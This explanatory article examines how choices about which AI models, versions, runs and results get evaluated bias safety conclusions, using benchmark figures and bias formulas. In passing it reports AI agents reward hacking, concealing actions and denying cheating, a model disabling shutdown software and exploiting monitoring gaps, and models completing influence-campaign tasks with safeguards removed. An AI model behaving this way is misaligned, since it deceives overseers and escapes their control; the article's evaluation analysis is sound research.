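# How the choice of which models and behaviors get evaluated biases conclusions about AI safety

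## How selection enters safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's capabilities or tendencies that are relevant to harm. For example, it might measure whether a model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus, or how often the model lies to its user. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, counts something as an evaluation if it has a specific property to assess, a method for gathering evidence about that property, and a way to draw conclusions from the evidence. The method is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to every model, with the result reported as a percentage.

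Developers test their own models (first-party evaluation) and report the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), nonprofits and security companies. Most public data on model safety still come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

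Capability tests measure what a model can do when pushed, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do when left to choose. Grey and Segerie imagine a model that writes malicious code on request but never unprompted, so a score for its coding skill reveals little about its habits. A single score can also mix capability with propensity. A model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest or just know more. Both kinds of test measure stand-ins for harm. Evaluators of biological risk, for example, do not carry out attacks, so they measure things like whether a model shortens the planning, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

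General claims about AI safety extend whichever results are public to every model or every use. This creates a selection effect, which means that the observed cases differ from the full set of cases the claim covers because of how the observed cases were chosen.

### From a model to a headline

In December, Cawley (2026) reported for TechRadar that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are "far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks". The article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, had the subheading "The end of reward hacking?" Reward hacking means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job. The numbers came from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup had just launched. Getting from the models to that headline involved at least five choices.

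Someone has to choose which models to evaluate. In early December, Gray Swan's tracker had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan had run 54 of them through its chemical-weapons test and 20 through its cheating test, so 58 had no cheating score. Describing a model as "far less likely" to cheat therefore compares it only with the others among those 20.

Evaluators also choose which version of a model to test. One product name can cover several variants (training checkpoints, sizes, fine-tuned copies), and the same variant behaves differently with different instructions, filters and tools around it. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, drew on 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools, and Claude did poorly on voting logistics. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.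 Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes Anthropic's objection that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, and the nonprofit's reply that the web interface gave comparable results. Collecting more answers through the developer interface would not have settled whether the two interfaces gave comparable results.

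Evaluators also choose which behaviors to test. The headline of *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is based on one of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks, which tests cheating. Gray Swan's figures for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen are 18.6% on reward hacking, 17.0% on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% on dark patterns (manipulative tactics). The cheating score is an average over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A different 25 scenarios would give somewhat different scores and might rank the models differently.

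A model can also cheat on one attempt and behave on the next, so the result depends on which runs the evaluator counts. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times and publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Averaging is the right way to measure a propensity, but it is a choice, and other choices can give very different results. If a model cheats in 40% of runs, independently, and gets five tries at each task, an evaluator who keeps only the best-behaved try will record cheating on about 1% of tasks (0.4 to the fifth power), while one who keeps only the worst will record it on about 92%. Keeping the best run is often reasonable in a capability test, since a single success shows that the model can do the task. Developers exploit the same freedom on leaderboards, which are public rankings by score, when they test several variants of a model privately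 and publish only the best result.

Evaluators' last choice is which results to publish. Gray Swan's stated policy is to publish all of them. AISI, which has different duties, had tested more than 30 models by the time it wrote *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Journalists also choose which results to report. The table behind "The end of reward hacking?" also included Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated 62.8% of the time.

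### The population behind a claim

Whether any of these choices biases a conclusion depends on the target population, which is the full set of models, versions or situations that the conclusion is about. People who make claims about "AI models" rarely say which set they mean.

Google's entries in the cheating test can yield three different cheating rates, all correct, depending on whether the question is about the average released model, the average task or the frontier. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If these three were everything Google has released, the average released model would cheat in 29.8% of runs. If Flash also handled 80% of users' tasks and the other two 10% each (these shares are invented), the cheating rate for the average task would be 52.9%. If only Neon counts as a frontier model, one at or near the highest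 general capability available at the time, the rate for the frontier is 8.0%.

Each question calls for its own sample:

- For "all released models", an evaluator needs a list of releases, including the obscure ones that anybody can download and modify, and should draw from that list at random.
- For "models weighted by use", the thing to sample is tasks or conversations, so that a model with half the traffic supplies half the sample. The logs that would make this possible mostly sit with the developers.
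- Frontier models are few enough at any date that an evaluator could test every one, but someone has to decide where the frontier ends.

AISI explains how it selects models more clearly than most. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that represent the frontier and are most likely to be used in high-stakes settings, and AISI warns that it may not include all recent models. Many of the report's charts show the best model so far at each date, which is a sensible way to track the most advanced AI capabilities but a poor guide to the typical model on the market.

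### The size of the bias

With a target population fixed, there is an exact formula for the bias. Pick a model at random from the population. Let Y be its unsafe-response rate, the share of test prompts on which it does the unsafe thing. Let S be 1 if its result is public and 0 if not. Then:

E[Y|S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y,S) / P(S=1)

The claim is about E[Y], the average unsafe rate over the whole population, but a reader can see only E[Y|S=1], the average over models with published results. The left side, the difference between the two, is therefore the bias. On the right, P(S=1) is the share of models with published results, and Cov(Y,S) is the covariance, which measures how unsafe rates and publication vary together. The covariance is negative if models with higher unsafe rates are less likely to have published results, positive if they are more likely, and zero if there is no linear relation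 between the two.

The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The product Y×S equals Y for published models (S=1) and zero for the rest, so its average over the population is P(S=1) × E[Y|S=1]. The covariance of Y and S is this average minus the product of their separate averages, E[Y] × P(S=1), which comes to P(S=1) × (E[Y|S=1] − E[Y]). Dividing by P(S=1) gives the formula. The proof does not assume a normal distribution or a large sample.

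In a hypothetical population of 100 models, 50 fail a safety test 10% of the time and 50 fail it 40% of the time, so the true mean failure rate is 25%. If 80% of the safer group and 20% of the other group have published results, the published results cover 40 models at 10% and 10 at 40%, with a mean of 16%. The bias is therefore −0.09, or nine percentage points too low, which equals the covariance between failure rate and publication (0.08 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.045) divided by the published share (0.5).

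Changing the publication rates shows what drives the error:

| Safer models published | Less safe models published | Results on record | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50 | 16% |
| 8% | 2% | 5 | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 50 | 34% |

The second row has ten times as many published results as the first, but the estimate is the same because the ratio between the two publication rates is four to one in both. Having more results does make the wrong estimate seem more precise. With 50 results on record, the usual 95% confidence interval around 16% runs from roughly 13% to 19%, which is far from the true value.

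Selection can bias even very large surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been.

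Bradley and colleagues write the same identity with a correlation in place of the covariance. The error is the correlation between a case's value and whether it is recorded, multiplied by √((N−n)/n) and by the population standard deviation, where N is the population size and n is the number of recorded cases. For the 100 models, this again gives −0.6 × 1 × 15 = −9 points.

They could calculate the correlation only because the government had counted the vaccinations, and usually no such count exists. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* notes that the covariance in a closely related formula is hard to estimate because it depends on the missing answers. Safety evaluation has no official count of unsafe responses to check against, so the formula is mostly useful for working out the direction of a bias and how large it could plausibly be.

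### Why a result is missing

How well a reader can correct for the gaps depends on why they exist. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that began with a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. The definitions here follow *Generalizing treatment effects with incomplete covariates* (2021).

Results are missing completely at random when their absence is independent of the data. A disk failure that wipes out the scores of 30 models, without regard to what the models are or how they did, leaves the average of the remaining scores less precise but not biased. (The name came later. Rubin did not use it in 1976, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) notes.)

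Results are missing at random when their absence depends only on recorded information. The name is unhelpful because the gaps can be very lopsided. For example, an evaluator might publish results for 80% of models that run only on their developers' servers and 20% of models that anyone can download, choosing within each group without regard to safety. If these groups have averages of 10% and 40%, as in the hypothetical example, the raw mean is still 16%. But a reader who knows each model's group, and that the groups are the same size, can average each group separately and take the midpoint of the two averages, which gives the true 25%.

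Results are "missing not at random" when their absence depends on what they would have shown, even after accounting for all recorded information. For example, a developer might run a test, see a failure rate of 40%, and therefore leave the result out of the system card. Outside readers cannot distinguish that model from one that nobody tested. Reweighting by known groups does not correct for the omission, and the remaining statistical methods rely on assumptions that cannot be checked against the published data.

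So whether readers can correct the 16% mean of the 50 published results for selection depends on what else they know. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) quotes Rubin's conclusion that statisticians should "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often", advice that would also help readers of safety scores.

### Safer or more dangerous

Selection can make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. Developers run most of the tests and have products to sell, which creates pressure toward favorable results. But people who look for failures publish the ones they find. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss cases in which frontier models exploited the test setup instead of completing the task, and caution that these cases are not estimates of how common the behavior is. Someone who read only such collections would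 think AI more dangerous than its average behavior warrants.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The headline about OpenAI and Anthropic models cheating far less appeared five months later. The two reports need not contradict each other or show dramatic progress, because "cheated" can be true of a model at any rate above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, 0.8%, and at that rate it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

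Published scores alone do not reliably reveal the direction of the bias either. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats results absent from public benchmark tables as missing not at random, because researchers choose which datasets to report. It tries to estimate from these tables whether unrecorded factors that make a result more likely to appear are also associated with higher scores. Eight of its 13 attempts failed, with the estimated correlation stuck at its limit of plus or minus one. The other estimates differed in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. The paper presents these results as a warning, not a measurement. The benchmarks test capability, but there is no obvious reason why safety scores would be easier to interpret.

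Evaluators can introduce these biases without cheating. The Facebook vaccine survey went wrong largely because of whom it reached and what it adjusted for. It underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its weighting ignored education. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for a good reason, to prevent misuse, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether those tasks resemble the threats they are meant to represent.

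## Which models get tested

China's leading AI companies have published safety results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. These figures come from *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report.

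SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model. Companies may have tested some of the 813 privately. Even published results can't always be traced to a model. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT's tests have found high safety and security risks, but it anonymizes most of its results, so readers can't tell which Chinese models did badly.

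The 3.6% is a share of releases, so an obscure model counts as much as a flagship. If the 31 models with results were the most popular, the results could cover a large part of what people use. The period also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and what a company published then is a poor guide to what it publishes now.

With so few results, even a weak link between safety and publication can cause a large error. In the correlation version of the bias formula, the factor √((N−n)/n) is 1 when half the models have results, but about 5.2 when 31 out of 857 do. If unsafe-response rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of −0.1 with publication, the published average would be 7.7 points too low, compared with 1.5 points if half the models had results.

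SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so the 3.6% figure is not evidence that American companies disclose more. A fair comparison would need a similar count for the United States that includes small and specialized models and uses the same rule for matching results to releases. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers American developers, but it reviews companies rather than individual models. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A company could have an excellent framework and still publish nothing about most of its smaller models.

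A similar gap exists for capability results in India. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for public scores from 12 organizations that the Indian government supports to build models. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published results across several areas, and most of the others had published none in the areas surveyed. Sarvam-105B was the best Indian model on every general knowledge and reasoning benchmark that had an Indian score. In practice, "the best Indian model" meant the best model from the company that publishes its results. Agarwal and Jain note that a score may be missing because nobody ran the test, the developer kept the result private, the developer left it out for strategic reasons, or the test did not apply. The public record does not show which reason applies, either for these models or for SemiAnalysis's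 813 releases.

### How outside testers choose

Third parties can fill some of these gaps, but they have their own reasons for picking one model over another.

Popularity is one factor in which models get tested. DeepSeek is among the most closely watched AI companies in China, and in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported tests of its latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software intended to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. A little-known company's model might do the same without anybody checking. Well-known models therefore tend to have more findings, both good and bad, because they are tested more.

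Academic testing is also concentrated on a few developers' models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 papers that tested language models in medicine, in which 65.7% of the evaluated models came from OpenAI. In Gringras and Salahshoor's own collection of papers from several fields, four model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama) account for 86.7% of the papers whose main model they could identify.

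Anyone with an account can test a closed model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, but only with the developer's safeguards in place. Some evaluators get more access. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where the safeguards are engaged. An outsider cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards without help, so this kind of result exists only for developers that cooperate. If developers with more dangerous models are less willing to cooperate, the results will make closed models as a group look safer than they are.

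Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Without asking permission, a tester can keep that copy unchanged for years, study its internal workings, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Outside testers can also supply results that a developer hasn't reported. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Z.AI reported no cyber benchmark results for its open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran its own tests and found cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

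The same openness can make comparisons lopsided. If a researcher publishes a table showing how many hours of retraining it takes to remove each model's safeguards, closed models will be missing, and readers may take their absence for a clean record. On tests that can be run on any model, open models do not always score worst. In Gray Swan's cheating test, open models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, but InternetUA reports that two closed models, Grok 4.7 (at 50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse.

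Cost also affects which models get tested, although this is harder to document. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor planned to use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to read the papers in their collection, but switched to a DeepSeek model partly because it cost about 7% as much per token (a token is a short piece of text). They were choosing a research tool, not a model to evaluate, but a university group with a small budget faces the same prices. They warn that grants without money for model access may leave independent researchers testing older models on free accounts, though they did not measure how often this happens.

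Testers who focus on frontier models still test only a few. All five models in the AISI test that Constantin reported on cheated at cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. If AISI had drawn five models at random from a large population in which only 55% would cheat on such a test, there would still have been a 5% chance that all five cheated. AISI did not draw them at random, and most models that companies release are not frontier models.

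### The lag behind the frontier

Academic researchers do much of the third-party testing, and they tend to test models that developers have already surpassed. To measure how far behind these models are, Gringras and Salahshoor used language-model keywords to search OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers, for work published from January 2022 to the beginning of April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates. They then used the DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Their audit focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

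For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap between the highest-scoring model tested and the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time of testing. They used scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an ECI score of 150.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with a calculable gap. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers had a gap of zero. The gap grew by 4.07 points per publication year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

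These numbers depend on when each test took place, and most papers do not say. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyze, only 18.4% gave a date. For the others they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They then tried other assumptions:

| Assumed test date, where the paper gives none | Papers | Median gap (ECI points) |
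|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| No assumption (only papers that state a date) | 746 | 3.52 |

The gap for the 746 papers that state a date is about a third of the headline figure. This may be because researchers usually take longer than 180 days to publish, which would make the assumed test dates too late and the frontier used for comparison too advanced. It may also be because people who record when they ran a test take more care to use a recent model. The 746 papers are not a random sample, since 28% of the medical papers gave a date and only 5% of the coding papers did.

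The audit is good evidence that academic tests lag behind the frontier and that the lag is growing, but weaker evidence that the typical lag is 10 points. The lag and its growth stayed positive under every assumption about dates, and when Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the ECI with either of two other capability scales. They also mention a separate study of 11,628 records on language models in medicine, which measured how old the newest model named in each paper was at publication and found a widening lag.

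Vague model names add more uncertainty. Of the 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 whose best model counted as GPT-3.5 or older, only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models, and the audit treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo by default. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

A paper can fall behind the frontier in two ways. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the model that was at the frontier during the test. Tier lag occurs when researchers test a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, although a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, is already available. Gringras and Salahshoor count tier lag only if the developer released the two models within 90 days of each other, because otherwise the difference may just reflect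 a newer generation.

Suppose a researcher tests a small model with an ECI of 130. The same company released a larger model with an ECI of 138 in the same week, and by the time of the test, the best model on the market has an ECI of 150. Testing the larger model would have removed 8 points of the 20-point gap. The other 12 points come from advances at the frontier between the release and the test.

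For the 4,014 papers with an eligible stronger sibling, the median tier lag was 12.63 points. It had to be positive because the comparison included only papers whose tested model had a stronger sibling. Its size depends on the date used for GPT-4 and on the choice of capability scale. In 2,588 of the papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger sibling was GPT-4. The audit's data put the two exactly 90 days apart, the most allowed, but by OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 they are 91 days apart. Correcting the date lowers the median to 8.54. On one of the alternative capability scales, the median is zero.

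Readers may not notice that a paper is about an older or weaker model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds that an abstract does this rise by 23% with each publication year. Researchers are therefore drawing broader conclusions from the models they test while those models fall further behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist in response.

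They caution that a paper that tested models behind the frontier is not necessarily wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they do not know whether a newer model would have changed the result of any given paper. They also do not know why researchers chose the models they did, and they could not separate the effects of slow publication, cost and limited access. In two relevant subject areas, their search found only an estimated 60% of the papers that qualified, although the models tested in a sample of the missed papers were no closer to the frontier.

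The audit found no evidence that people who want to show AI failing pick older models. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, and the confidence interval (−0.79 to 0.20) includes zero.

The audit covers applied capability tests, and a lag like this could distort safety claims in either direction. Testing an old model will understate the danger that AI can help someone break into a computer network, but it may overstate the danger that AI gives patients bad advice, if newer models have stopped making the same mistakes. Knowing the size of the lag is not enough to tell which error is more common.

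### One company, several models

The choice of which of a developer's models to test can affect results more than the choice of developer. In Gray Swan's cheating test, where lower scores are better, Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) scored much closer to the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), than to Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

Google's rank therefore depends on which of its models is considered. Neon trails OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places, but is far ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Flash comes last among the 20 models tested.

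Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Neon, and "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the difference between the two may reflect both generation and tier. But models within the newer generation also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's cheating rate is more than twice Gemini 4 Neon's, although Gray Swan's reports on them are dated six days apart.

On this test, it hardly matters which of OpenAI's newest models is evaluated. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, almost the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, so either result would have given a good idea of the other. But nobody could have known this in advance, and judging Google's models by testing only one would have been badly misleading.

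News reports add another round of selection. Faisal's headline was about OpenAI and Anthropic, while *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French article about the same results, led with Google's worst model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers yet another model and includes sections on independent external testing. Someone who wants to know whether Google's AI is safe could get a different impression from each of these.

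A fairer comparison between companies would match models by role, such as each company's most capable or cheapest model. It could also test every model and weight the results by how much each is used. Gray Swan's tracker allows some of these comparisons because it covers several models from the same developers, but its coverage is uneven. Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions, in which members of the public try to make models misbehave, have included 147 models since September 2024, while 78 models have their own reports.

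### Models used only inside companies

The most capable models may not be available to the public. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan's charts end with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic labels as internal. Anthropic had released none of them, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on overall capability. OpenAI's loss curve, published two weeks before Kaplan's, also included an unreleased model from November.

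These charts are useful evidence that stronger models exist, but neither loss nor a capability score measures how often a model lies or cheats. Most third-party testers cannot measure this in the stronger models themselves, because they work with models they can buy access to or download. Gringras and Salahshoor defined the frontier as the best publicly available model and excluded papers that tested only unreleased ones. The gap between the models in academic papers and the best models in existence is therefore larger than their figures suggest.

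A model can cause harm before its release. Employees may give it access to internal code and computer systems, and AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Release decisions can also bias conclusions about safety. If a company tests four models and holds back the one that behaves worst, tests of its released models will make its AI development look safer than it is. Companies also hold models back for other reasons, including cost and unfinished training, so an unreleased model is not necessarily dangerous.

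OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on internal deployment, which is listed in the outline that *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows. But a system card usually accompanies a release, so such a section can omit models the company never releases.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. This could produce evidence about models that outsiders otherwise never see, but only at companies that agree to it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

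California's SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025, requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so officials may know about risks that do not appear in public results. Readers therefore cannot assume that nobody did an assessment just because none was published.

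### Compute thresholds

Laws also influence which models get tested. Legislators cannot list future models by name, so California and the European Union use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models face extra duties.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from rewards). Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. Smaller developers do not have to publish these summaries, and neither duty applies to a model below the threshold,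 however capable it is.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", as the Act defines it. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

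Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 credits the statement to a social media post by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) attributes it to Kaplan's article and quotes a further remark that many of the models "used considerably less". According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the stages after pretraining. This matters because California also counts those stages.

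If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Any that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still fall within the EU's presumption. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that the largest models, including the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more than 10^26. McCandlish also said that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. Outsiders who rely on such estimates may wrongly think that a law covers a model.

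A fixed compute threshold can stop covering models of a given capability if training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach that capability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). A model that takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations this year would be well above California's threshold. Next year, an equally capable model would take 0.9 × 10^26 and fall below it. Three years after that, another would take about 3.3 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's threshold as well, so the duty to report would no longer apply to models just as capable of causing harm.

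Developers can still test models that the law does not cover, and many publish results voluntarily. But they decide which results to publish, and that decision may depend on what the test showed. A law that requires results for every model above a threshold avoids this problem within the covered group. Those results cannot support a claim about all models, because the law covers only the models that took the most compute to train.

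Other triggers would select different models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. This could cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses, as well as models that companies use only internally. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models built on the same pretrained base would have the same pretraining loss even if later training had made one much better at hacking, so a rule based on loss alone would treat them the same.

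## Which version of a model gets tested

Evaluators test a particular version of a model, and the product name may not identify which one. Programmers have used the name deepseek-chat to reach DeepSeek's chat model since May 2024. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the same name for ten successive releases, so two people who tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart may have tested very different models. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give this example in *Silent Updates*, a study of what AI companies disclose about changes they make after launch.

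### What one name can cover

Some versions differ in their weights. Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers who get access before launch may receive a checkpoint that the developer then trains further. After launch, the developer can train the model more or quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, but Groq, another host, doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

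Versions can also differ in the software around the weights. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and can rewrite it at any time. Filters block some requests and answers, search tools supply fresh information, and a router may decide which of several models handles a question. Settings control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Changing any of these can change the responses users get, even though the model's name stays the same.

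How testers access the model also matters. Most people use a consumer app, while programmers connect their own software through a developer interface, or API. Microsoft's Azure service also sells access to OpenAI's models, but by default it applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Azure may therefore block a request that OpenAI's API would let through.

Removing a model's safeguards can be enough to reverse a test result. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether its models could plan and run a political influence campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks when the safeguards were removed. The refusals indicate what an ordinary customer could get from Opus 4.7, while the completed tasks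 indicate what it could do for somebody who defeated its safeguards.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and is not publicly disclosed. To learn whether an outsider can connect a published safety test to the system customers now receive, they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

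The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety testing. One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. The average was 16.4 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

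The totals mix some very different things, and the separate measures are more informative:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety-relevant behavior across versions | 6 of 9 |
| Compares it across variants released together, such as standard and mini | 6 of 9 |
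| Repeats its safety evaluation for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an exact version that customers can lock in | 5 of 9 |
| States which exact version a general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version behind its safety results | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a specific model version | 0 of 9 |
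| Discloses which exact version runs in its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

(Two of the nine have no comparable chatbot, hence the seven in the last row.)

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which dated version produced the scores. Outsiders also cannot work out which edition of OpenAI's usage policy governed the tested model, because the policy applies to the whole service.

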